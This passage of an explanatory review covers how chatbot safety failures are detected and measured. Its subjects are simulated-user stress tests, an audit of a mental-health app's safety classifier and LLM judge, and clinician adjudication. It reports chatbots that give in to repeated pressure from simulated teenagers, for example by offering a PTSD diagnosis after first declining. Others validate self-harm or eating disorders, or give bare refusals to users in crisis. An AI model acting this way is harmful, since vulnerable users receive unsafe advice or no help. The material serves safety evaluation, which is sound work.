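Testers can also run the conversations first and look for classes afterwards. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had apparently contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. OpenAI's GPT-5 reduced each case to what the chatbot did and what followed. It then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, 2,160 scenarios in all. It also wrote the user's messages for each scenario, following clinical descriptions of how the condition gets worse.

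Four models answered these messages. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm more likely and marked 51,693 replies, or 37% of those it judged, as harmful. The team turned each harmful reply, together with the user message before it, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering program grouped similar lists, and GPT-5-mini named each group after reading 10 to 15 examples.

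| Group | Harmful replies | Patterns within it | Scenarios it mostly comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression escalation | 11,612 | 2 | Homicide (87%) |
| Emotional minimisation | 18,150 | 2 | Psychosis (38%), suicide (21%), depression (17%) |
| Maladaptive support | 15,396 | 9 | Addiction (55%), often to the chatbot itself |
| Eating disorder enablement | 6,535 | 2 | Anorexia (94%) |

Two of the four groups nearly match conditions the team chose at the start. The clustering method likely caused this, because messages about skipping meals resemble each other whatever the chatbot answers. The 15 patterns have only 13 distinct names, because GPT-5-mini named three of them "Minimizing Emotional Distress".

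The patterns within the third group are more useful. One is replies that romanticise the user's attachment to an AI, and another is bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that", to people in crisis. A designer thinking only about dangerous advice might have left refusals out. But 98% of these refusals came from one model, Llama 4 Maverick, so the class would hardly exist if the team had tested a different model. Euryale, a community-made role-playing model, had a similar influence on the totals, producing 41% of all the harmful replies.

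The automated judge, GPT-5-mini, is another weak point. The man who automates his bills comes from this study, in which Google's Gemma 3 called his preparations practical and brave. GPT-5-mini was given a scenario description that showed where his story was heading, while Gemma had to infer it, so GPT-5-mini may have judged such cases harshly. It was also shown each exchange without the earlier conversation, which would have made it hard to detect a slow spiral of the kind Chandra and colleagues describe. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did not compare its labels with clinicians' labels and say this still needs to be done.

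### Changing one reply at a time

If a log shows that chatbots give worse answers to users who argue, the cause may be the arguing, or it may be that those users have harder problems. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by copying conversations. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager. When the chatbot refused a request or set a limit, the program made copies of the conversation up to that point. In one copy the teenager accepted the limit, in another they asked again in a different way, and in a third they used emotional pressure. Other copies varied how much the teenager disclosed and whether they accepted an offer of outside help.

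The design produced 983 versions of the scenarios, which yielded 32,555 conversations across 18 chatbot configurations. In half of these, the chatbot received a "teen-aware" instruction with the user's age and a request to put safety first. A language model graded every conversation against 22 criteria. Fourteen concern acute harm, such as suicide and abuse, six concern medical and therapeutic limits, and two concern romance and emotional dependence. The team based the criteria on clinical and child-safety guidance and on what the clinicians thought a chatbot should do in 72 early scenarios, then revised them over 11 rounds. The team also drew on tests for adults, including VERA-MH, which covers suicide risk.

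When the teenager pushed back, failure rates rose by the following numbers of percentage points.

| Criterion | No added instruction | Teen-aware instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Don't assist dangerous substance use | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Don't diagnose mental-health conditions | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Don't give personal medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Don't diagnose physical conditions | 7.3 | 4.5 |

One simulated 16-year-old had nightmares about an aunt who used to hit them, and asked whether this was post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The chatbot correctly answered that it couldn't diagnose anyone, and a test that stopped there would have recorded a pass. But the teenager complained of being sent away and kept asking, and after several more exchanges the chatbot said that PTSD was likely.

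These increases cover only chatbots that initially set a limit, since there was otherwise no limit to push against. The comparison leaves out any chatbot that diagnoses at the first request, so a small increase doesn't by itself show that a chatbot is safe.

Mock and colleagues report an overall failure rate of 43.3%, or 24.9% with the teen-aware instruction, but they count a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario. The average scenario has about nine versions. If a chatbot failed in 6% of versions independently, it would fail at least once in $1-0.94^9$, or 43%, of scenarios. Real versions share much of their text, so their failures aren't independent and the true rate per conversation must be higher than 6%. It is probably well below 43%, because the failure rates without the instruction were 19.9% for teenagers who accepted outside help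 and 23.7% for those who declined it.

Mock and colleagues could also look for causes, which reviewers of logs often can't, because nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they wrote before replying. When this reasoning missed a risk, 66% of replies failed. The failure rate was 58% when it identified the risk but didn't plan every required step, and 14% when it included a full plan. Some chatbots decided to skip or delay a step, almost always because the teenager had refused it, which may partly explain the effect of pushing back. A language model labelled the reasoning, and the saved text may omit some of what influenced the reply. Still, the results suggest that chatbots that overlook hints need to recognize them better, and that those that see the danger but drop the subject need a rule for what to do after a refusal.

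Other teams will find this test harder to repeat than advocates of testing usually suggest. Mock and colleagues provide their criteria, prompts and methods but withhold the full scenarios, some of which involve requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse. MLCommons keeps its official prompts secret for a different reason: developers could train their models on them. Both decisions are sensible, but they mean outsiders have to rely on the people who ran the test.

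### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

The main objection to this work is that a language model playing a patient may not write like a real one. It may be more articulate and answer questions more readily, and it won't close the app as a bored user might. If so, the testers' classes could cover failures that real users seldom provoke and miss the ones they provoke every day.

Schmidgall and colleagues have some of the best evidence on how simulated users compare with people. They ran the same 60 scenarios with psychiatrists playing the patients and with simulated patients, and used the same automated grader to score both sets. The trained chatbot's interviews had a median of 60 turns with the psychiatrists and 16 with the simulated patients. Both the trained chatbot and the untrained version scored higher with simulated patients, and the gap between them grew from 0.21 to 0.34 on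 a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation was also poor at showing which scenarios the training had helped with. Across scenarios, the correlation between the gains measured with the two kinds of patient was only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero.

The trained chatbot was trained on this simulator and may have learned its patterns, but that can't explain why the untrained version's scores rose as well. A difference in the chat software may account for part of the gap. The psychiatrists are also an imperfect standard. As Schmidgall and colleagues point out, a psychiatrist playing a patient may present symptoms as neatly as a textbook, so the simulator may differ from real patients more than the study measured. OpenAI's simulated self-harm conversations may also have differed from real ones, since they showed a decline that the company couldn't find among its real users.

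One reply from testers is that simulation correctly showed which chatbot was better, since the trained chatbot did better with both kinds of patient and in every category of skill. That supports using simulated patients to compare versions of a chatbot, but an operator who used them to rank failure classes by frequency could easily get the order wrong.

Another reply is that clinicians check the realism. For *SAFE-Teen*, four clinicians compared two candidate simulators, and the winner was rated "very realistic" in seven of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other five. But the clinicians knew that every conversation was simulated, and no teenagers took part. Clinicians know how adolescents talk in a consulting room, which may differ from how they write to a chatbot when alone. A more convincing test would be whether teenagers could tell real chats from simulated ones in a mixed set.

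The matched copies offer a better defence. If the simulated teenager uses dated slang, it does so in every copy, so the effect should largely cancel when Mock and colleagues subtract one failure rate from another. This doesn't work when the unrealistic part is the behaviour being tested. In one transcript, a simulated 14-year-old keeps asking the chatbot to say "I love you" until it does. Real teenagers might give up after two attempts or be more inventive, and the size of the increase in the failure rate depends on which they do.

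Even with a more realistic simulator, designers would find only the kinds of failure their tests allow for, as happens when predefined classes are counted in live traffic. Chandra and colleagues describe their most important discovery, the "Empathy-Validation Trap", as previously undocumented. But it is a case of the validation spiral, one of the six failures they had listed before the search began, so the search found new routes to a failure they already knew. They also turned their results into a library of 23 patterns, some of which can't have come from the simulations alone. One is that a chatbot's constant availability may weaken a user's social skills, which the simulations couldn't show because a simulated patient has no social life. Chandra and colleagues offer their results as design knowledge and recommend studies with people before anyone bases clinical decisions on them.

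Starting from real events somewhat reduces the designer's influence. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used reported harms for this reason, though they acknowledge that their 18 cases reflect what journalists and lawyers happened to hear about. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians could base scenarios on their own patients, with identifying details removed. Testers can also ask reviewers to read some simulated conversations without a list of criteria and write down whatever worries them. Mock and colleagues collected free-form safety concerns on 30 conversations and revised their criteria after the reviews, but in the full run the automated judge could record only the 22 kinds of failure it was given.

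## How rare critical events are found, and how many are missed

In *SAFE-Teen*, an automated judge graded every simulated conversation. On a live service, clinicians can read only a small part of the log, so a taxonomy based on their reading includes only failures from the conversations selected for them. Operators can select conversations by waiting for users to complain, running automated triage over the whole log, or randomly sampling the conversations that triage did not flag.

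### Waiting for complaints

User complaints are easy to collect and can reveal things about the user's situation that no reviewer can see, but few users complain. In the Parkinson's study, users left feedback in 267 of the 2,035 conversations, and in 239 of those it was entirely positive. The 28 conversations with some negative feedback added only 12 to the 212 that the triage had flagged. Lange and colleagues mention a complaint in just one of the nine critical events. Potts and Sudhof found a similar pattern in everyday chats, where users showed no visible reaction to 79% of failures.

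Drug safety has the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to decide how common a side effect is. The number of reports depends on how many people notice the problem, blame the drug and report it. For the same reason, an operator who gets ten complaints in June and twenty in July can't conclude that the chatbot got worse.

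### The Ash audit

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) searched 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, for suicidal thoughts and for self-harm without intent to die. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot. A fifth, Matteo Malgaroli, declares no competing interests, but the paper lists the company among the funders of his research.

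Ash has two safeguards. The conversational model, which writes the replies, should recognise risk and give crisis resources such as 988, the US suicide and crisis lifeline. A separate safety classifier monitors only the user's messages. Its first stage flags any message that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If the check confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues count a conversation as a failure if it contains a real risk and neither safeguard gave the user any resources.

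The researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An LLM judge read each conversation four times and decided each time whether to flag it. Language models can give different answers about the same text, so the number of flags out of four roughly measures how clear the case is. Two psychologists reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged and the classifier had missed, and a third settled their disagreements.

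In September one flag was enough. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the team required three in December. The judge's model and instructions stayed the same.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Flags required, out of four | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Left for clinicians to review | 276 | 68 |
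| Confirmed risk conversations | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed risk conversations, and the conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The conversational model could sometimes use context that the classifier lacked. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed the risk, but the conversational model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

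All three failures involved self-harm. In one, the user wrote the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut themselves and who had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later. The user left positive feedback saying that the urge had gone, so a search based on complaints would not have found the conversation. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether this third case was a failure, but Stamatis and colleagues made the stricter choice and counted it.

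In the September batch, all three confirmed failures had three or four flags, and none of the 318 conversations with only one or two flags was a confirmed failure. The higher threshold would therefore have missed no confirmed failures in that batch. Whether it missed any in December is unknown, because conversations with one or two flags were not reviewed.

The fall from three failures to none doesn't show that Ash improved. If it had still failed in three of every 45 such conversations, the chance of no failures in December's 35 would have been about 9%.

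### Three failures, three rates

The three failures can be given as very different percentages.

| Denominator | Failure rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 sampled conversations | 0.015% | How often a conversation of any kind contained a failure that the audit found |
| 800 conversations flagged by the judge | 0.38% | How often a flagged conversation turned out to be a failure |
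| 80 confirmed risk conversations missed by the classifier | 3.75% | How often the conversational model also failed after the classifier had missed the risk |

The paper's abstract gives 0.38%, the least useful of the three rates because it depends on how many false alarms the judge raises. With December's threshold in both months, the judge would have flagged 482 conversations instead of 800, and the same three failures would have made the rate 0.62% with no change in Ash's behavior. If the judge had flagged every conversation, the rate would have been 0.015%. Stamatis and colleagues describe 0.38% as the rate at December's threshold, but 576 of the 800 conversations came from September, when one flag was enough.

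The paper's methods section defines the main measure differently, as the share of confirmed risk conversations in which neither safeguard gave crisis resources. This rate matters most to a user in danger. The audit can't determine it exactly, because clinicians did not review the 456 conversations that the classifier flagged. If all 456 were real risks, the safeguards failed in 3 of 536 risk conversations, or 0.56%. If none were, they failed in 3 of 80, or 3.75%. Both figures leave out any failures that the judge missed.

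### What zero failures in 600 can rule out

The team looked for those by drawing 600 conversations at random from the 20,000. Clinicians read them without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found a risk in six conversations, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. At December's threshold, the judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations.

Zero failures in a sample doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each conversation fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

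$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for samples larger than about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. For the Ash sample it gives 3/600, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of conversations contain a failure.

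Only 1% of the sampled conversations involved any risk, so a chatbot that never gave anybody crisis resources would have failed in about 1% of all conversations. A limit of 0.5% on the overall failure rate therefore can't rule out a chatbot that fails about half the people at risk.

Ash handled all six risk conversations correctly, but with so few conversations, the usual 95% interval for its failure rate with users at risk runs from zero to about 46%. At a 46% failure rate, it would still have a 2.5% chance of handling six in a row correctly ($0.54^6 \approx 0.025$). The rule of three allows a 5% chance instead, which lowers the upper limit to 39%. The judge's 100% sensitivity comes from the same six conversations, and its interval goes down to 54%.

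*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The blinded review's sample for judging how Ash treats people at risk was six conversations, not 600 or 20,000.

How thorough the search was depends on what counted as a risk. The judge was instructed not to flag users who are resisting an urge to self-harm and have ways of coping or, in most cases, users who have passing thoughts of death but promise not to act on them. These exclusions are defensible in an app where such thoughts are common and a needless crisis message can damage a user's trust. But if the clinicians made similar exclusions, a conversation in which a woman wrote that she wished she were dead but would never act on it would not count as a missed event, however badly Ash replied.

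Stamatis and colleagues also estimate how many failures the judge missed. They divide the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity and get a total of between 3 and 5.5 in the 20,000 conversations. This assumes that Ash fails no more often in conversations the judge misses than in those it catches. It seems more likely that Ash fails more often in the missed conversations, because a hint too faint for the judge to detect may well be too faint for Ash. The estimate from the random sample doesn't need this assumption, and its upper limit of 0.5% would allow up to 100 failures in 20,000 conversations.

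The sample can also be used to estimate the safety classifier's miss rate. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involved a risk, there were about 200, and the classifier missed at least 80 of them (40%). Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true total could be as high as about 430, which would make the 80 missed conversations about 19%. Even at that rate, Ash's users depended heavily on the conversational model as a second safeguard.

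### When most of the flags are wrong

The judge flagged only five of the 594 harmless conversations in the random sample, a specificity of 99.2%. Whether this is good enough depends on how rare the event is. The table shows what the same specificity would produce in 100,000 conversations if the judge caught every real event.

| Share of conversations with a real event | Real events flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
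|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 833 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 841 | 11% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 842 | 1% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, because nearly all the conversations are harmless in every row. At a prevalence of 1%, about half the flags are right. At 0.1%, clinicians have to read roughly nine or ten flagged conversations to find one real event, and at 0.01%, about 85. An operator who extends a judge from suicidal thoughts to a much rarer danger should therefore expect a far smaller share of its flags to be right, even if the judge is just as accurate.

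False alarms also inflate any count that relies on the judge alone. In the random sample it flagged 1.8% of conversations when the clinicians found a risk in only 1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with rule-breaking online content, gives a formula for the relative error:

$$\frac{f}{\theta} - (1 - r + f),$$

where $\theta$ is the true share of events, $r$ is the judge's sensitivity and $f$ is the share of harmless items it flags. For Ash, this is 0.0084/0.01 − 0.0084, an overcount of about 83%. When events are rare, the first term is usually much the larger, so false alarms raise the count by more than missed events lower it. The paper adds that its false alarms were seldom completely harmless and usually came close to breaking a rule.

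A judge that misses most events causes the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an LLM judge that monitored AI agents carrying out transactions, and found that it detected only about 18% to 22% of the known patterns of failure. The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p_{\text{app}} + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1},$$

where $p_{\text{app}}$ is the share the judge flags, $s_e$ its sensitivity and $s_p$ its specificity. If this judge reports faults in 10% of conversations, the true share is somewhere between 29% and 56%, depending on the specificity. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing at all, and then the formula is useless, because no correction can turn an absence of flags into an estimate. The operator needs people to read some of the conversations.

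Reading conversations at random can't replace triage. By the rule of three, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, more than a year's full-time work for one clinician. A sample of 600 has about a 6% chance of including such an event.

Finding one event also isn't enough to measure how often such events happen. For *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), reviewers read 4,800 conversations from GitHub, a code-sharing site, that a language model had labelled non-toxic, and found that four were toxic. That is a rate of 0.083%, with a 95% interval of 0.023% to 0.213%. Even with thousands of conversations read, the upper limit is about nine times the lower one.

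Random samples of this size are best for finding fairly common failures that the triage doesn't recognise, such as the drug errors in the Parkinson's study.

### How many critical events the Parkinson's triage missed

The neurologists' sample of 100 conversations had four critical errors. If that 4% rate holds for all 1,803 conversations that the triage had rated good, about 72 of them contained a critical error. The 95% interval for the rate is 1.6% to 9.8%, or 29 to 177 conversations.

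Lange and colleagues warn against adding these four events to the five found through flags and complaints to get a rate of 0.44%. Those five came from a search of the whole log, so each counts once. Reviewers read only one in 18 of the conversations rated good, so each of the four events found there represents about 18 events.

Weighting the events in this way gives 5 + 72, or about 77 critical events. Flags and complaints found five of these, about one in 15. Across the interval, the share found ranges from 3% to 15%. This estimate is crude because some conversations rated good were probably also flagged or drew complaints, so the two groups may overlap. The total also counts a wrong statement about how long a tablet lasts the same as a failure to help a suicidal user.

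Even so, the triage probably missed more than 80% of the critical events, not the "few percent" that the paper mentions.

The Ash judge seems to do much better, since clinicians found no risk in any of the 589 sampled conversations it had not flagged. But its task was easier. It had to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, mostly in users' messages, whereas the Parkinson's triage had to detect a medical error in a fluent answer about amantadine. An operator can't assume that a judge that does well on the first task will do well on the second.

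### Choosing which conversations to read

A random sample represents only the conversations that could have been drawn. All 20,000 Ash conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these users may differ from the rest in distress, trust and engagement. People who hide their self-harm from everyone might refuse to share, while people who trust the app might both agree to share and confide more. The failure rate among users who did not share their data could therefore be higher or lower.

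A larger sample of users who share their data would not show how often failures occur among those who don't. Suppose half the conversations on a service come from users who share their data, and the failure rate is 0.02% in their conversations and 0.2% in the others. The overall rate is then 0.11%, more than five times the rate auditors would find if they read every conversation available to them. The operator could get some idea of the difference without reading private conversations by comparing how often the safety classifier shows its banner to each group.

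The Ash audit also excluded conversations with fewer than three messages, so it left out anyone who wrote once, read the reply and never came back. In the Parkinson's study, 42% of conversations were like this. A bad first answer may matter most in these conversations, because the chatbot has no later chance to correct it.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the conversations that reviewers can read. The operator divides the log into groups, or strata, and reads more from those where failures seem likely. It then weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of the log:

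$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of conversations in group $h$, $N$ is the total and $\hat p_h$ is the failure rate that reviewers found in that group.

Suppose a judge has passed 10,000 conversations, 1,000 of them with low confidence. Those 1,000 contain 20 missed events, and the other 9,000 contain two. A simple random sample of 600 would find one or two events on average. Reading 300 from each group instead would find about six, giving reviewers more examples from which to define classes of failure. They would probably find none in the larger group, but by the rule of three it could still contain up to 90 missed events. A good estimate of the total therefore also requires reviewing conversations from the larger group.

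*Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026), a finance paper, used this method to check an automated screen for mentions of workforce disruption in company calls. Its author classified 250 rejected excerpts, drawn from several ranges of the screen's score, and weighted the results by the size of each range. The interval for the estimated share of rejected excerpts that were relevant was 1.3% to 8.8%, similar to the one in the Parkinson's study. The author then combined this estimate with the number of relevant excerpts the screen had kept, and concluded that the screen caught about 73% of all relevant excerpts. An operator needs this second figure to know what share of a problem's cases its triage finds.

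Reviewers should not know which conversations the screen rejected, because they may read those less carefully. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which selected mental-health conversations from a larger set of test conversations about health, mixed 150 rejected conversations with those that its screen had selected or marked as borderline. Three clinicians read them all in random order without seeing the screen's labels. A different language model then reread all the remaining rejected conversations, and those it rated clearly or possibly relevant went to the same clinicians in a new blinded round. An operator could do the same with a log, using the hidden conversations to measure how much the triage misses. The second round would recover some of what was missed.

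Lange and colleagues chose a simple random sample because they had no earlier evidence about where missed failures might be. All four missed events concerned medicines, which came up in 46% of conversations, so they now have some evidence. They suggest stratifying future samples by language or age, mainly to check whether the chatbot serves some groups worse than others, but users gave their age in only 11% of conversations. Stratifying by topic would be more practical, because the triage already records it for every conversation. A second sample could draw mostly on conversations about medicines and take the rest from other topics, which might reveal a new kind of failure.

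## How clinicians decide that an event is critical, and how far they agree

Sampling determines which conversations clinicians read. Which events they then call critical depends on clinical adjudication, the procedure they use to reach and record a verdict. Two teams that read the same conversations but used different procedures could confirm different failures, and would then build different classes from them.

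### A procedure borrowed from clinical trials

Drug trials have a similar problem when doctors at many hospitals report suspected heart attacks. Some doctors apply looser standards than others, and some know which drug the patient took, so many trials send the reports to an adjudication committee. *Clinical Adjudication Committees* (Rooney, 2020) describes such a committee as typically three or more blinded, unbiased experts who review suspected endpoints (the outcomes a trial counts) and adverse events to a common standard.

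Trial protocols differ in how they run these committees. In *Assessment of clinical effect and treatment quality of immediate-release carvedilol-IR*, a heart-failure trial, cardiologists from outside the trial decide at the start how to classify events and how much information they need to do so. In *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the committee works from redacted records. Two reviewers discuss each case, and the chair decides if they can't agree. In *The effect of SENATOR*, which concerns drug reactions in older hospital patients, reviewers work alone and don't review events from their own hospital. Each rates how likely a drug is to have caused the event and, separately, how severe the event was.

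An operator could adapt this to a conversation log as follows.

1. Before reading anything, the clinicians write down what counts as critical, with examples, and what they need to see in order to decide.
2. A colleague removes the automated label, the user's rating and the name of the model.
3. Two clinicians read the whole conversation, along with any documents the system retrieved, and each records a verdict and a reason without consulting the other.
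4. If the verdicts differ, a third clinician decides, or the first two discuss the case.
5. The team keeps the original verdicts, because it can't measure agreement from the final ones.

The chatbot studies follow parts of this procedure. Stamatis and colleagues had a third psychologist settle disputes, but they blinded reviewers to the automated results only for the random sample. The routine review included only conversations that the LLM judge had flagged as suspicious, so a reviewer who knew how they were selected also knew the judge's result.

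Lange and colleagues relied on discussing borderline cases. This could correct false alarms but not catch errors that a neurologist had overlooked completely, because each neurologist read a different half of the random sample. The 4% they found may therefore be too low even for the 100 conversations they read.

### Grading harm that nobody saw

Clinicians judge an event to be either critical or not, but an operator deciding what to fix first also needs to know how bad the harm could be. Medicine has several scales for this. The World Health Organization's has five degrees: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body, has nine categories. Category A is a situation that could lead to an error, and B is an error that never reached the patient. Errors in C and D reached the patient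 without causing harm, though those in D required monitoring or treatment to make sure of that. Categories E to H cover increasingly serious harm, and I is death.

Both scales are easiest to use when the reviewer knows what happened. Without that knowledge, a reviewer could place the case of the woman who took her blood-pressure tablet twice almost anywhere on either scale.

| What happened after the chatbot reassured her | WHO degree | NCC MERP category |
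|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | C |
| She fainted and needed minor treatment | Mild | E |
| She fell, broke her wrist and spent two nights in hospital | Moderate | F |
| She fell and died of a head injury | Death | I |

The log is the same in all four cases, so a reviewer who has only the log must grade potential harm. If the reviewer grades the worst plausible outcome, a large share of medication errors will count as potentially fatal and the scale will no longer help set priorities. If the reviewer grades the most likely outcome, a chatbot that ignored suicidal thoughts will usually get "none", because most people who mention such thoughts don't attempt suicide that night. Two clinicians who agree on all the facts can give different grades because one grades the worst case and the other the most likely one. It would be better to record severity and likelihood separately, as the drug-reaction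 committee does, and to assume that the user follows the advice.

Clinicians can grade potential harm when they have enough background on the case. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), experts used a WHO framework to grade the potential harm of bad suggestions about what to do next for patients in 61 published cases. The cases had known final diagnoses, which chatbot logs seldom include. When a simulated doctor made these suggestions, language models repeated on average 58.4% of the mildly harmful ones but 32.1% of those that could have caused death, a difference that a single overall rate would have hidden.

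### Three studies, three questions

The agreement figures from studies of live chatbots look as if they could be ranked.

| Study | What the clinicians had to decide | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's review of more than 1,800 replies | Is this reply desirable or undesirable? | 71% to 77% |
| Ash audit | Does the user show a risk of suicide or self-harm, and if so, did Ash give crisis resources? | 97% (332 of 343) |
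| Parkinson's study | Does the conversation contain a critical safety issue? | Not measured |

The Ash psychologists had the easiest question. They could simply check whether a transcript contained a hotline number, so they mainly had to agree on whether there was a risk. OpenAI asked its clinicians to judge the quality of replies in deliberately hard conversations. Two psychiatrists may both understand a reply to a delusional user correctly but disagree on whether it is suitably gentle or evasive.

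The mix of cases matters as much as the question. Suppose two reviewers read 100 conversations. They both call two critical and both clear 92. They split on the other six, with each reviewer calling three of them critical. They agree on 94%, which sounds excellent. But each reviewer cleared 95 conversations and called five critical, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$, and

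$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37.$$

Kappa is low because nearly all the conversations the reviewers agreed on were harmless. Eight conversations got a critical rating from at least one reviewer, but only two got one from both. A team would therefore report two critical events if it required both votes and eight if it accepted either, a fourfold difference that comes only from the rule for settling disputes.

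If the same reviewers had read a set in which about half the conversations were critical, and had again disagreed on six, three in each direction, agreement would still be 94% but kappa would be 0.88. A high kappa from a test set with many crises is therefore weak evidence of how well the same clinicians would agree on ordinary traffic.

The Ash figure stays fairly high after this correction. If both psychologists used the three possible labels about as often as the final verdicts did, chance agreement would be 64% and kappa about 0.91. But the audit confirmed only three failures, and the psychologists disagreed about 11 conversations, so they could have disagreed about all three failures and still had 97% agreement overall.

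OpenAI's figure is harder to convert to kappa, because the company doesn't say what share of the replies its clinicians disliked. If they disliked half, 71% to 77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they disliked a fifth, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28, which is poor. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair".

Lange and colleagues did not measure agreement because they had time for only 100 readings and preferred to cover 100 conversations once rather than 50 twice. As a result, nobody can tell how much the 4% depends on which neurologist read which half. The team plans to have both neurologists read some of the same conversations in future. If they choose these at random from the conversations rated good, 20 shared conversations would contain about one critical event at the current rate, far too few to show whether the neurologists agree on such events. The 45 suspicious conversations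 sent to the neurologists would be more useful, since five were critical and many of the others were presumably close calls.

### The VERA-MH validation

The most detailed evidence on agreement comes from simulated conversations. VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. One language model plays the user and another grades the chatbot. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an early version of the test against clinicians' judgments.

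The researchers wrote ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and in openness about it. Three language models played each profile in conversations with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3), which made 90 conversations. The raters were six clinicians with 8 to 21 years' experience. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation on five dimensions without knowing which chatbot they were judging. This produced 1,350 ratings.

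Clinicians rated each dimension as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". The last rating was mainly for conversations without any sign of risk. Clinicians used a 30-item form that listed which behaviours led to which rating, and the worst behaviour on a dimension determined the rating for that dimension.

All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases. In 113 cases two agreed and one didn't, and in one case all three differed. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle several raters and categories, was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82), above the 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues had set as the threshold for reliable agreement.

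When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other (63 of the 229 pairs that differed). The form partly explains this, because a single item can move a conversation from the best rating to the worst. If one clinician thinks that "please talk to someone you trust" is enough encouragement to seek human support and another doesn't, their final ratings may be two steps apart even though they read the reply in nearly the same way.

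The psychologist was outvoted in only seven of the 113 votes that split 2–1, compared with about 38 expected by chance. The majority verdict therefore matched the psychologist's rating in 443 of 450 cases. The psychologists may have been better at the task or more familiar with the thinking behind the form. Either way, agreement among psychologists may be a poor guide to how a more varied group of clinicians would vote.

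### Where the LLM judge was milder or harsher

GPT-4o then graded the same conversations using the same form. Its alpha with the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81. The table gives the share of ratings that were "high potential for harm", and how often GPT-4o's rating was harsher or milder than the majority's when both marked the dimension as relevant.

| Dimension | High potential for harm, clinicians | High potential for harm, judge | Judge harsher | Judge milder |
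|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | 1.5% | 0% | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Confirms risk by asking | 53.7% | 50.0% | 5 of 76 | 8 of 76 |
| Guides the user to human care | 49.6% | 55.6% | 10 of 75 | 4 of 75 |
| Keeps the conversation supportive | 0.7% | 0% | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Follows the boundaries for an AI | 13.7% | 3.3% | 9 of 76 | 12 of 76 |

The judge was too strict about referrals to human care and too lenient about the other two dimensions on which chatbots often failed. An operator who looked only at the total would miss this bias, because the judge was harsher in 25 cases and milder in 25. Referrals were also hard for the clinicians, who weren't unanimous about them in 34% of conversations, compared with 25% across all dimensions.

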